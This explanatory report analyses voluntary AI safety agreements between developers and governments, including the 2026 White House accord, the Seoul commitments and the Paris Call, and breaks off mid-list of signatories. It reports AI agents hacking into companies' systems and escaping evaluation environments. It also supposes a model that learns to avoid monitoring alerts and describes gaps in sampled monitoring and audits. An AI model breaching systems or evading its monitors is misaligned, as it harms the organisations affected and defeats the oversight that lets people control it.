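# Voluntary agreements between AI developers and governments

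## What are quasi-diplomatic agreements between AI developers and governments?

Developers of advanced AI models and governments that want some say over those models increasingly deal with each other through signed pledges, testing agreements, memoranda and summit declarations. Most of these are short, have little or no legal force, and resemble diplomatic documents more than regulation. On 29 September 2026, for example, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

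In a one-page document, referred to here as the White House accord, AI companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump likened the document to a constitution and called it "morally binding". After a closed lunch, company executives stood together on the White House driveway while Trump took questions for about half an hour, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision, had broken into other companies' systems. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI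 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

### The defining features

An agreement is quasi-diplomatic when an AI developer and the executive branch of a government negotiate it as counterparts and both sign it publicly, and when it creates few or no duties that a court would enforce.

The least familiar feature of these agreements is that governments and companies negotiate as counterparts, since governments normally consult companies and then decide. The White House accord contained no dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the dates came out of a December 2026 meeting between the six companies and the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs. The Paris Call, a declaration that several governments and companies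 signed in November 2026, puts them on a similar footing. The Dutch foreign ministry filed its copy, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), under the heading "Diplomatic statement", and the list of signatories places chief executives directly after heads of state and government.

Duball notes that the White House announced no mechanism to enforce the accord. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the December dates as binding, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed them. Stan more accurately calls the same pledges voluntary.

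The Dumfries House Principles are a borderline case. Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed them in early December 2026. The principles are ten statements about keeping AI safe and under human control. Negotiations began after King Charles III invited the participants to a meeting in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on British-American relations, drafted the text. The principles have the ceremony of a state agreement, but they lack a counterpart from the executive branch, which the White House accord has, because a constitutional monarch does not direct the government and the Ditchley Foundation is a private body.

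### How they differ from regulations, contracts and treaties

A regulation binds every company within its scope, and a company that breaks it faces a penalty. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI with cars, for which a US federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. AI companies choose which voluntary agreements to sign, so their obligations under them can differ, and a company that signs nothing takes on none. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed the accord. They did not sign the Call, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), published the day after the Paris meeting. Microsoft signed the Call but is not among the accord's six signatories.

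A procurement contract legally obliges the supplier to deliver a product and the government to pay for it, and either side can sue. The agreements discussed here involve no sale, although the same two parties often do business elsewhere. For example, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models* (Koh, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 officers of Singapore's government technology agency use Anthropic's coding tool and that the country's sovereign wealth fund is a major investor in the company. In October 2026 a Singapore ministry also signed a memorandum with Anthropic on evaluating its models. Nothing suggests that the state's commercial ties to Anthropic have distorted the evaluations, but because of those ties, the memorandum alone gives an incomplete idea of what each side wants from the other.

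Treaties bind states to one another under international law, and companies cannot make them. Governments also handle the texts of treaties and quasi-diplomatic agreements differently. Parties to a treaty settle on an authentic text because they may later dispute its wording, but the Paris Call exists in at least two wordings. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification" to that list, as does the Dutch version. The lists of signatories also differ. Canada listed six states and ten companies on 9 November, while the Dutch page a day later listed nine states, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. Canada describes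 the text as open to new endorsements, which explains the additional states but not why the Dutch page lists one fewer company.

### Four forms

The agreements take four main forms, and the direction in which the promises run is a useful way to tell them apart.

In a collected pledge, several companies make the same voluntary commitments to one government. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes at a government's request, without a statute requiring it. The White House accord is a collected pledge because, although Trump also signed it, all the steps in it are for the companies to take.

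A bilateral testing agreement gives a government body access to one company's models to evaluate them. The US Commerce Department's testing centre announced three in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

A memorandum of understanding is a signed statement of intended cooperation, normally worded so that it is not legally binding. Anthropic's memorandum with Singapore covers technical exchanges, local skills development and responsible AI adoption. It gives the government less than a testing agreement would. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, told reporters that Singapore gets no priority access to the company's unreleased models.

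In a joint declaration, governments and companies sign one text, usually at a summit, and both make commitments. Developers that signed the Paris Call agreed to disclose the known risks of their models, and governments agreed to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The table lists the main agreements since mid-2023.

| Date | Agreement | Form |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments: seven companies, with eight more in September | Collected pledge |
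| November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit: governments and leading developers back state testing of new models | Chair's statement, a forerunner of the joint declaration |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul summit: 16 companies | Collected pledge |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic with the US AI Safety Institute | Testing agreements |
| February 2025 | Anthropic with the UK government | Memorandum of understanding |
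| July 2025 | OpenAI with the UK government | Memorandum of understanding |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind with the UK government | Memorandum of understanding |
| 5 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI with the US testing centre | Testing agreements |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord: six companies and President Trump | Collected pledge |
| 14 October 2026 | Anthropic with Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information | Memorandum of understanding |
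| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call: six states and ten companies on the day | Joint declaration |
| 3 December 2026 | White House publishes deadlines for the accord's promises | Follow-up to a collected pledge |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Borderline case |

### Terms that recur

Nearly all of these texts concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A model that counts as frontier when the parties sign may no longer qualify a year later, even though the wording of the commitment stays the same.

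Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model's capabilities and safeguards before its public release. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, in which the US standards agency NIST announced the May 2026 agreements, reports that developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure capabilities that refusals would hide from an ordinary user. Evaluators from across government may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May 2026, the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

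National AI safety institutes do this work, though most no longer officially use that name. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. UK AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute.

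A frontier safety framework is a company's own published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A framework might require stronger protection against misuse and theft before the company releases a model that can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The company writes the thresholds and, in most cases, also judges whether a model has crossed them. Governments can ask companies to promise to have such a framework, as they did in Seoul in 2024.

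Lawyers use the term "soft law" for written norms that are meant to guide conduct but that no court can directly enforce, such as international declarations and industry codes. Nearly everything in the table is soft law. Trump's phrase "morally binding" is a fair lay description of the obligation on those who accept it.

### Why governments bargain

Governments negotiate with AI companies they could regulate partly because the companies have the models. Officials can crash-test a production car without its maker's help, but they can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access. Even the companies have limited knowledge of their models. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said when announcing the Singapore memorandum that with a newly trained model "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are". Finding out takes specialist staff, and the public bodies are small.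 CAISSI has $10 million, while Anthropic alone could be valued at up to $2 trillion. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money.

Developers also know more than governments about accidents. Koh recounts that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian healthcare database in June 2026 and that Australia's prime minister revealed it only in September. A senior Singaporean minister has since called on developers to share information about such incidents promptly. Sellitto replied that Anthropic would do so as quickly as it responsibly could, which lets the company decide the timing.

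Most governments, including those of the UK, France and Singapore, also have limited authority over the companies that make the strongest American models, and the US government may have its own views about who sees those models. In September 2026, the White House wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Other governments can therefore rely on an agreement with an American developer only as long as the US government tolerates it.

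This reasoning explains Singapore's position much better than it explains the United States'. All six companies in the White House accord are American, and Congress could require them to submit their models for testing, though missing expertise might make such a law clumsy. The choice to bargain is largely political. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to stifle the technology, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave reporters a different reason, saying that technological change had made the legislative ideas in an earlier House report obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

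### Three tests of effectiveness

Evidence cannot settle whether such agreements "work" because the question is too vague. It divides into three narrower questions, and an agreement can do well on one but poorly on another.

Checking whether the companies keep their promises means comparing what they have done with the text, which is easier when the text is precise. Under the December schedule, each of the six companies is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and anyone will be able to check that if the companies disclose it. The accord itself refers to "robust internal controls", which are much harder to check because two honest observers could disagree about whether a company has them.

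Judging whether a promise changed what a company does requires comparing its actions with what it would have done anyway. Rugaber and colleagues point out that companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of the steps in the White House accord. A company can fulfill such commitments without changing its routine. Stan observes that there is a deadline for hiring auditors but none for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on time and learn nothing from the audit for a long time. Useful evidence of a change would include a delayed release, a safeguard that a company added after outside testing, or a clear difference between companies that signed and similar ones that did not.

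The hardest of the three questions is whether the agreement displaces something stronger, because the answer depends on what laws legislatures would otherwise have passed. Duball describes the White House accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. If no bill was going to pass, the accord displaced nothing, and even a small improvement in conduct is a gain. But if it eased the pressure on Congress at a moment of public alarm, the harm could outweigh any good the auditors do. The text leaves both readings open, saying that it may in time make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as mission accomplished, by Basu's account.

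## What have AI companies promised the White House?

AI companies have made two sets of promises to the White House, one under President Joe Biden in July 2023 and one under President Donald Trump in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made both. The 2023 promises mostly concerned things outsiders could see, such as published reports on new models, while the 2026 accord is mostly about how a company supervises itself.

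### The July 2023 commitments

On 21 July 2023, the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies made eight undertakings:

1. to test models by internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, with attention to misuse, societal risks and national security;
2. to work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
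3. to invest in cybersecurity and in protection against insiders, so that nobody steals unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
4. to give outsiders incentives to find and report flaws;
5. to develop watermarks or similar tools that show when audio or visual content comes from AI;
6. to report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses are appropriate;
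7. to prioritize research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. to develop frontier systems that help with society's greatest challenges, such as detecting cancer early.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023. Apple became the sixteenth company in July 2024.

The commitments vary greatly in how much they require. The promise to publish a report with each significant new model is specific, and anyone can notice when a report is missing. A promise to "work toward" sharing information is much weaker, because a few meetings would satisfy it. The promise to prioritize research sets no budget or staffing level, so it would be nearly impossible to show that a company had broken it. The last commitment covers work that the companies had commercial reasons to do anyway.

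The wording also limited which models the promises covered. Promises that referred to particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The July text gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier, so the models people were using at the time were exempt. The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the promises cover nearly every flagship model released since. If the frontier moves with the industry, they cover only a model that beats all its competitors, and a company that stays slightly behind the leader never has a model in scope. The first reading fits the named examples better, but the text does not rule out the second.

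The companies intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Congress has not passed any, so federal law has not ended the 2023 commitments. It is less clear whether a state law or the European Union's AI Act would end them.

### The four steps in the White House accord

Trump posted the accord on his platform, Truth Social, on the evening of the signing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as two pages long, including a page of signatures. The companies helped write the accord. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg said the leaders had drafted a list of principles.

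Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The text then sets out "four layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

The first layer is internal controls. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how far a model pursues the aims its developer intended, during both training and deployment. This monitoring covers "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had already disclosed such incidents. Taken literally, "ensure" would make any further incident a breach. A company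 would more likely argue that it promised to have controls, not that they would never fail, and the grammar of the sentence supports that argument.

The second layer, which has had less attention than the others, requires each company to "empower an internal team" that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any problems. This separates the people who run the controls from the people who check them. Banks have long organized their risk management similarly, on the theory that staff are poor judges of their own work. The accord does not specify whether the team can delay a release or to whom it reports if an executive overrules it. Without such powers, the team would have little authority.

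In the third layer, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company deals with what they find. Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

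### Comparing the two sets of promises

| Subject | July 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | Internal and external red-teaming | Internal controls during training and deployment |
| Outside scrutiny | External red-teamers, and incentives for people who report flaws | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Oversight inside the company | A general promise to empower trust and safety teams | An internal checking team and an independent board committee |
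| Models that break into other systems | Red-teaming to cover cyber capabilities | Controls to ensure that models do not do so |
| Sharing information | With other companies and governments | Regular meetings of the companies on standards |
| Public reporting | Reports on significant new models | Not among the four steps |
| Security of model weights | Investment in cybersecurity and insider protection | Not among the four steps |
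| Labelling AI-generated content | Watermarks or similar tools for audio and visual content | Not among the four steps |
| Bias and privacy | Research on both | Not among the four steps |
| Models covered | Generative models beyond the frontier of the time | Frontier models |
| Duration | Until regulations cover the same issues | No end date |

The most serious loss is public reporting. Under the 2023 commitments, a journalist or academic could read a company's report on a new model and look for gaps. The findings instead go to the company's directors under the accord, so an outsider may learn that a committee exists but not what was reported to it.

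The accord is stronger than the 2023 list on what happens before release. Much of the list concerned publicly released models, whereas the accord's controls also apply during training. This matters because not all of the recent incidents involved released products. In the four cases that Anthropic reported, according to Mascellino, its models reached the internet from evaluation environments and then entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Reports on new public releases would have helped little in those cases.

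The accord's board committee is also a substantive addition, because in 2023 no particular person inside a company had to answer for the commitments. A director who sits on a safety committee and receives an auditor's report can't plausibly claim ignorance of a problem. But the change may be small for some companies, such as OpenAI, which set up a board safety and security committee in 2024.

### Who signed and who did not

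Five of the accord's six companies had already made the 2023 commitments, four with the original group of seven in July and Nvidia in September. The sixth is xAI, which Musk launched that July. The text fits Nvidia least well, because Nvidia mainly sells the chips that other companies use to train their models.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both were among the first seven companies in 2023. The four steps and the deadlines that followed therefore do not apply to two of the largest companies in the industry. Both develop their own models and rent out computing power that other developers depend on. Microsoft's absence does not suggest that it objects to such arrangements in general, since it has a testing agreement with the US government and signed the Paris Call.

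### What "morally binding" means

Scribner and colleagues report that Trump explained the phrase to reporters that day. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake", he said, adding that the companies would be policing each other.

A company whose model caused a disaster would suffer commercially whether or not its chief executive had signed the accord, so that risk has little to do with the accord. None of the four steps gives a company the right to inspect a competitor or see its auditor's findings. The regular meetings on standards are the only channel the accord provides between competitors, and a company could attend all of them without learning whether a competitor's controls work.

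House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood beside Trump, was more exact, calling the accord a "statement of principles" that sets out expectations and describing the commitments as voluntary. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes Trump saying he had signed "as president" and that the document was "a form of protection". His signature adds prestige, but it does not give the accord the force of an executive order, which directs federal agencies.

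The accord contains no penalty for a company that ignores it. When asked about dangers from AI, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could "nab" wrongdoers. Those agencies investigate crimes and threats to national security, and failing to appoint an auditor is neither. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers. The accord creates no grounds for a legal case against a company that breaks a public promise, though other laws may.

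The accord says it may in time make sense to write the steps into law, but this does not oblige the companies to support a bill or the president to sign one. According to Mascellino, the signatories committed to the steps whether or not legislation follows. The 2023 text was a little firmer about expecting regulation, since it treated the commitments as lasting until regulation arrived, while the accord treats regulation as one possibility.

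### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement, Rugaber and colleagues report. Five days later, on 4 October 2026, he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The name reflects an executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but the Force deals with AI in general.

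Overseeing the accord is at most part of the Super Intelligence Force's job. Trump said the Force would "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). It is also meant to coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. Because its first task is to keep American companies ahead, the Force has a reason to go easy on them when a safety measure would slow them down.

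Even so, the Force obtained something that the accord lacked. Three of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, attended the meeting with the six companies that produced the deadlines. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House's science and technology office, was there too. The news site Semafor reported the dates on 3 December 2026, and the White House published them on X later that evening. By Stan's account, each company is to do the following by 31 December 2026:

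- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

As of early December 2026, none of the five deadlines has passed. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts on time may at first have no agreed standard to audit against. The standards are internal, which suggests that each company will write its own. The companies have to announce only the roadmap and could do everything else in private. The board meeting is the weakest commitment, because the companies promised only to aim to hold one in January.

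### What would count as a breach?

The best-known part of the accord is the promise of an outside audit, and its wording leaves much to the companies' discretion. Each company is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

A company that had not engaged anyone by the end of 31 December 2026 would clearly have broken its promise. A breach would be much harder to establish once a company had engaged someone.

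The accord does not define "independent". American law largely defines the term for financial auditors, who may not, for example, own shares in a client or keep its books. No such rules apply here. An AI company could choose a firm that also sells it consulting services, or a small research group that depends on it for most of its income, and describe either as independent. Critics would object, but the company would not have violated the accord.

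The accord also requires only an "auditor or evaluator," though a thorough review would need both kinds of work. An auditor typically examines records and procedures, and might confirm that staff reviewed every alert without noticing that the model had learned to avoid triggering alerts. An evaluator tests the model itself, and might catch this behavior but never look at how the company handles alerts.

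The words "as intended" matter most, because the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company designs its monitoring to examine one in every hundred sessions in which an AI agent works unsupervised. If an auditor confirms that it does, the company has kept its promise, although nobody is watching the other 99 sessions. The clause does not give the auditor authority to judge whether the design is good enough. The minimum standards due in January could narrow this gap if the companies agree on demanding ones and publish them.

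The clause also does not specify what the auditor may see, so a company could withhold its most capable unreleased model, or the logs of an embarrassing incident, and still have a partnership with an auditor.

The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord does not require the auditor or the company to publish even a summary. A listed company, by contrast, must publish its financial auditor's opinion with its annual report, and investors notice if the opinion is unfavourable. Under the accord, an AI company could receive a damning assessment and still comply fully as long as it was dealing with the problems. Failing to deal with them would be a breach, but only people inside the company or the audit firm would know. The companies could fix much of this without any new law by publishing the auditor's name, its fees, what it had access to and a summary of what it found.

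### First reactions

The signatories did not present the accord as complete. Duball quotes Zuckerberg calling it "a start", as Amodei did. On the day of signing an agreement about how to address AI's risks, Amodei also told reporters that how to do so "is still under discussion".

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard of self-regulation, while noting that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Supporters of self-regulation have as much reason as its critics to want the terms of the audit settled, because the accord does not create a common standard if each company decides for itself what "independent" means.

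The academics whom Rugaber and colleagues consulted for the Associated Press disagreed. Shri Narayanan, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as balancing regulation against the freedom innovation needs. He pointed out that innovation includes work on making models safer, so rules that slowed research could also slow progress on safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Jia thought it crucial that the leading developers' intentions match the interests of the American public, and warned that incidents like the recent hacks would have greater consequences as models improve.

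Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the harm from unsafe decisions falls on the public.

Jia's objection is hard to answer from the accord's text. The company designs the controls, employs the team that checks them, picks the auditor and appoints the directors who read the results. If the company's interests conflict with the public's, for instance over whether to delay a profitable model, none of these people has a duty to side with the public. Pascal is right that the accord does nothing about competition, since a company that paused a release to fix its controls would still fall behind its competitors. His claim that only law can help is harder to defend. An honest auditor with good access could uncover a serious flaw that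 the company would want to fix for its own sake, and Narayanan's point about safety research would still hold under strict regulation.

The public seems closer to the sceptics. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken about a week before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper also reports that Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife together gave $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with Trump. The donation gives people who already distrust self-policing a reason to doubt that the White House will press the companies hard, though it does not show that the money influenced the accord.

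## What have AI companies agreed to at international summits?

The strictest promise AI companies have made at an international summit dates from Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. The companies that signed the Paris Call in 2026 made no such promise. Companies attended the first international AI summit, in 2023, as guests, but by November 2026 their chief executives were signing the same declaration as presidents and prime ministers.

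### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The UK held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration recognizing that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Companies attended, but only governments endorsed the declaration. On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met a smaller group of governments, without China, and developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed that governments should have a role in testing frontier models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society.

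No company signed this understanding. The British government published it as a chair's statement, which is the chair's own account of what participants agreed at a meeting. It did not oblige any developer to hand over a particular model, and individual companies and governments were to negotiate the terms of access later.

At the Seoul summit, which South Korea and the UK co-hosted in May 2024, AI companies signed their own text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later.

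The commitments centre on risk thresholds. Each company agreed to set the threshold at which a severe risk from one of its models would be intolerable, explain how it chose that threshold, and monitor how close its models came to it. For example, a company might decide that it cannot tolerate a model that gives people without scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model gives such help, the company has to add safeguards, and it may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. The company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard is good enough.

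The Seoul text is more demanding than anything in the White House commitments of 2023 because it describes a situation in which a company must give up a product. Its weakness is that the company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests, judges the results, and needs to consult its home government only "as appropriate". A company under commercial pressure could raise its threshold instead of holding back a model. The companies also agreed to publish their frontier safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, but several missed that deadline.

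### From safety to adoption

The Bletchley event was called the AI Safety Summit, but France named the summit it hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the UK refused.

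The largest announcements in Paris were about money, including €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, ran an exercise in connection with the summit and reported that AI and cybersecurity specialists were interested in working together more closely (ANSSI, 2025). Such exercises prepare organizations for attacks but do not commit developers to anything.

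India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Leading American and Indian developers announced two voluntary commitments there. They would share anonymized, aggregated data on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. They would also improve the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings.

Both commitments are mainly about adoption. A government that wants its citizens to use AI needs to know who uses it already and whether it works in their languages. Language testing also has some safety value, since a safeguard tested only in English may fail in Hindi. But the Seoul thresholds were meant to describe risks that would lead a company to withhold a model, and neither commitment does this.

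The Trump administration, which was hostile to new rules on AI, took office after the Seoul summit and three weeks before the one in Paris. The next hosts, France and India, wanted investment and wider access to the technology. The companies had little reason to resist an agenda that suited them commercially.

The French AI safety group CeSIA harshly criticized this approach in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). The title refers to the seven themes, or "chakras", of the New Delhi summit.

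### How safety returned to the agenda

Safety returned to the centre of summit diplomacy within a few months. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) links politicians' and executives' growing concern to AI agents that had tried, sometimes successfully, to hack businesses and governments.

Companies played only a limited part in the first responses. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems in the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The magazine describes it as an appeal by national leaders, so developers did not co-author it. France had not signed it when the article appeared.

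The companies' part in the Evian meeting is less clear. France hosted the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, at Evian in June 2026. The Paris Call lists "the G7 Evian AI meeting" among the efforts by policymakers, researchers and AI companies that it builds on. It cites the Seoul commitments by name but mentions no company commitment from Evian.

Seven weeks after the Call for Control, France put companies and governments on one list of signatories. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video. According to Stanciuc, they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft's president Brad Smith. France had used this format before, when it launched the Christchurch Call on terrorist content online with New Zealand in 2019.

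### The three commitments of the Paris Call

The signatories of the Paris Call agree that a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" is needed. They also make three commitments, which cover evaluation, accountability and information sharing.

Policymakers, researchers and developers commit to creating a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They are to develop shared technical standards and methods, focusing on misuse (including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and on models that escape human control as they become more autonomous or pursue aims their developers did not intend. The text also gives a supporting role to the international network of government testing bodies, which could help countries in different regions use and compare results.

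The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. For OpenAI and Anthropic, this partly restores the public reporting that the White House accord left out. But the signatories do not define "sensitive", so a company could withhold its most alarming results by arguing, sometimes rightly, that they would help attackers.

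On accountability, all signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognized. This is the strongest wording in the Call, but it applies only where such standards exist. Congress has not passed any for frontier models in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based. The Call then sets out separate duties for developers and governments.

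| Subject | Who | What they accept | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers | To disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | None |
| Outside testing | Developers | To support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
| Shutdown | Developers | To build fail-safe mechanisms, including for training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control" |
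| Removal of safeguards | Developers | To acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it | While preserving the benefits of open-weight models |
| Internal governance | Developers | To work on a clear structure with adequate resources and independent oversight | No date |
| Liability | Governments | To recognize that laws should clarify who answers for large-scale damage | No promise to pass a law |
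| Whistleblowers | Governments | To offer secure, confidential channels | For concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

The clause on outside testing has the most qualifications. A company that currently allows no outside evaluators could argue that continuing to exclude them is "consistent with existing practices". The general commitment a few lines earlier calls for independent third-party evaluation without such exceptions, but a company that wanted to refuse would point to the more specific clause.

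The shutdown clause is better because it covers training and internal use, so a developer cannot wait until release to build the means of stopping a model. It goes beyond the Seoul text in one respect, since that text contained no commitment to a working off switch. But the Seoul companies promised to stop under certain conditions, while the Call sets no threshold at which the Paris signatories have to use their shutdown mechanism.

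The words "within their control" also matter for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two of the signatories, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, have released such models, and neither can shut down a copy on someone else's computer. The Call addresses this problem only by having developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which means altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

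The signatories describe rapid alert systems as essential. They want to agree on how to classify incidents, and to exchange timely information about serious cyber incidents, loss of control and early signs of serious harm. Companies and governments could share these reports among themselves or with each other. However, the signatories agree only to consider building such a system. They recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", but set no date for deciding.

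The whistleblower clause is the most concrete promise governments make in the Call. It matters to the rest of the Call because outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has disclosed a known risk, but its employees may know. A government can keep the promise by setting up a reporting channel and protecting the people who use it, although in many countries real protection from dismissal would require a law.

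### Who signed, and who stayed out?

Early reports gave six countries and ten companies. The first list, which the Prime Minister of Canada published on 9 November, contained the following names:

- the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
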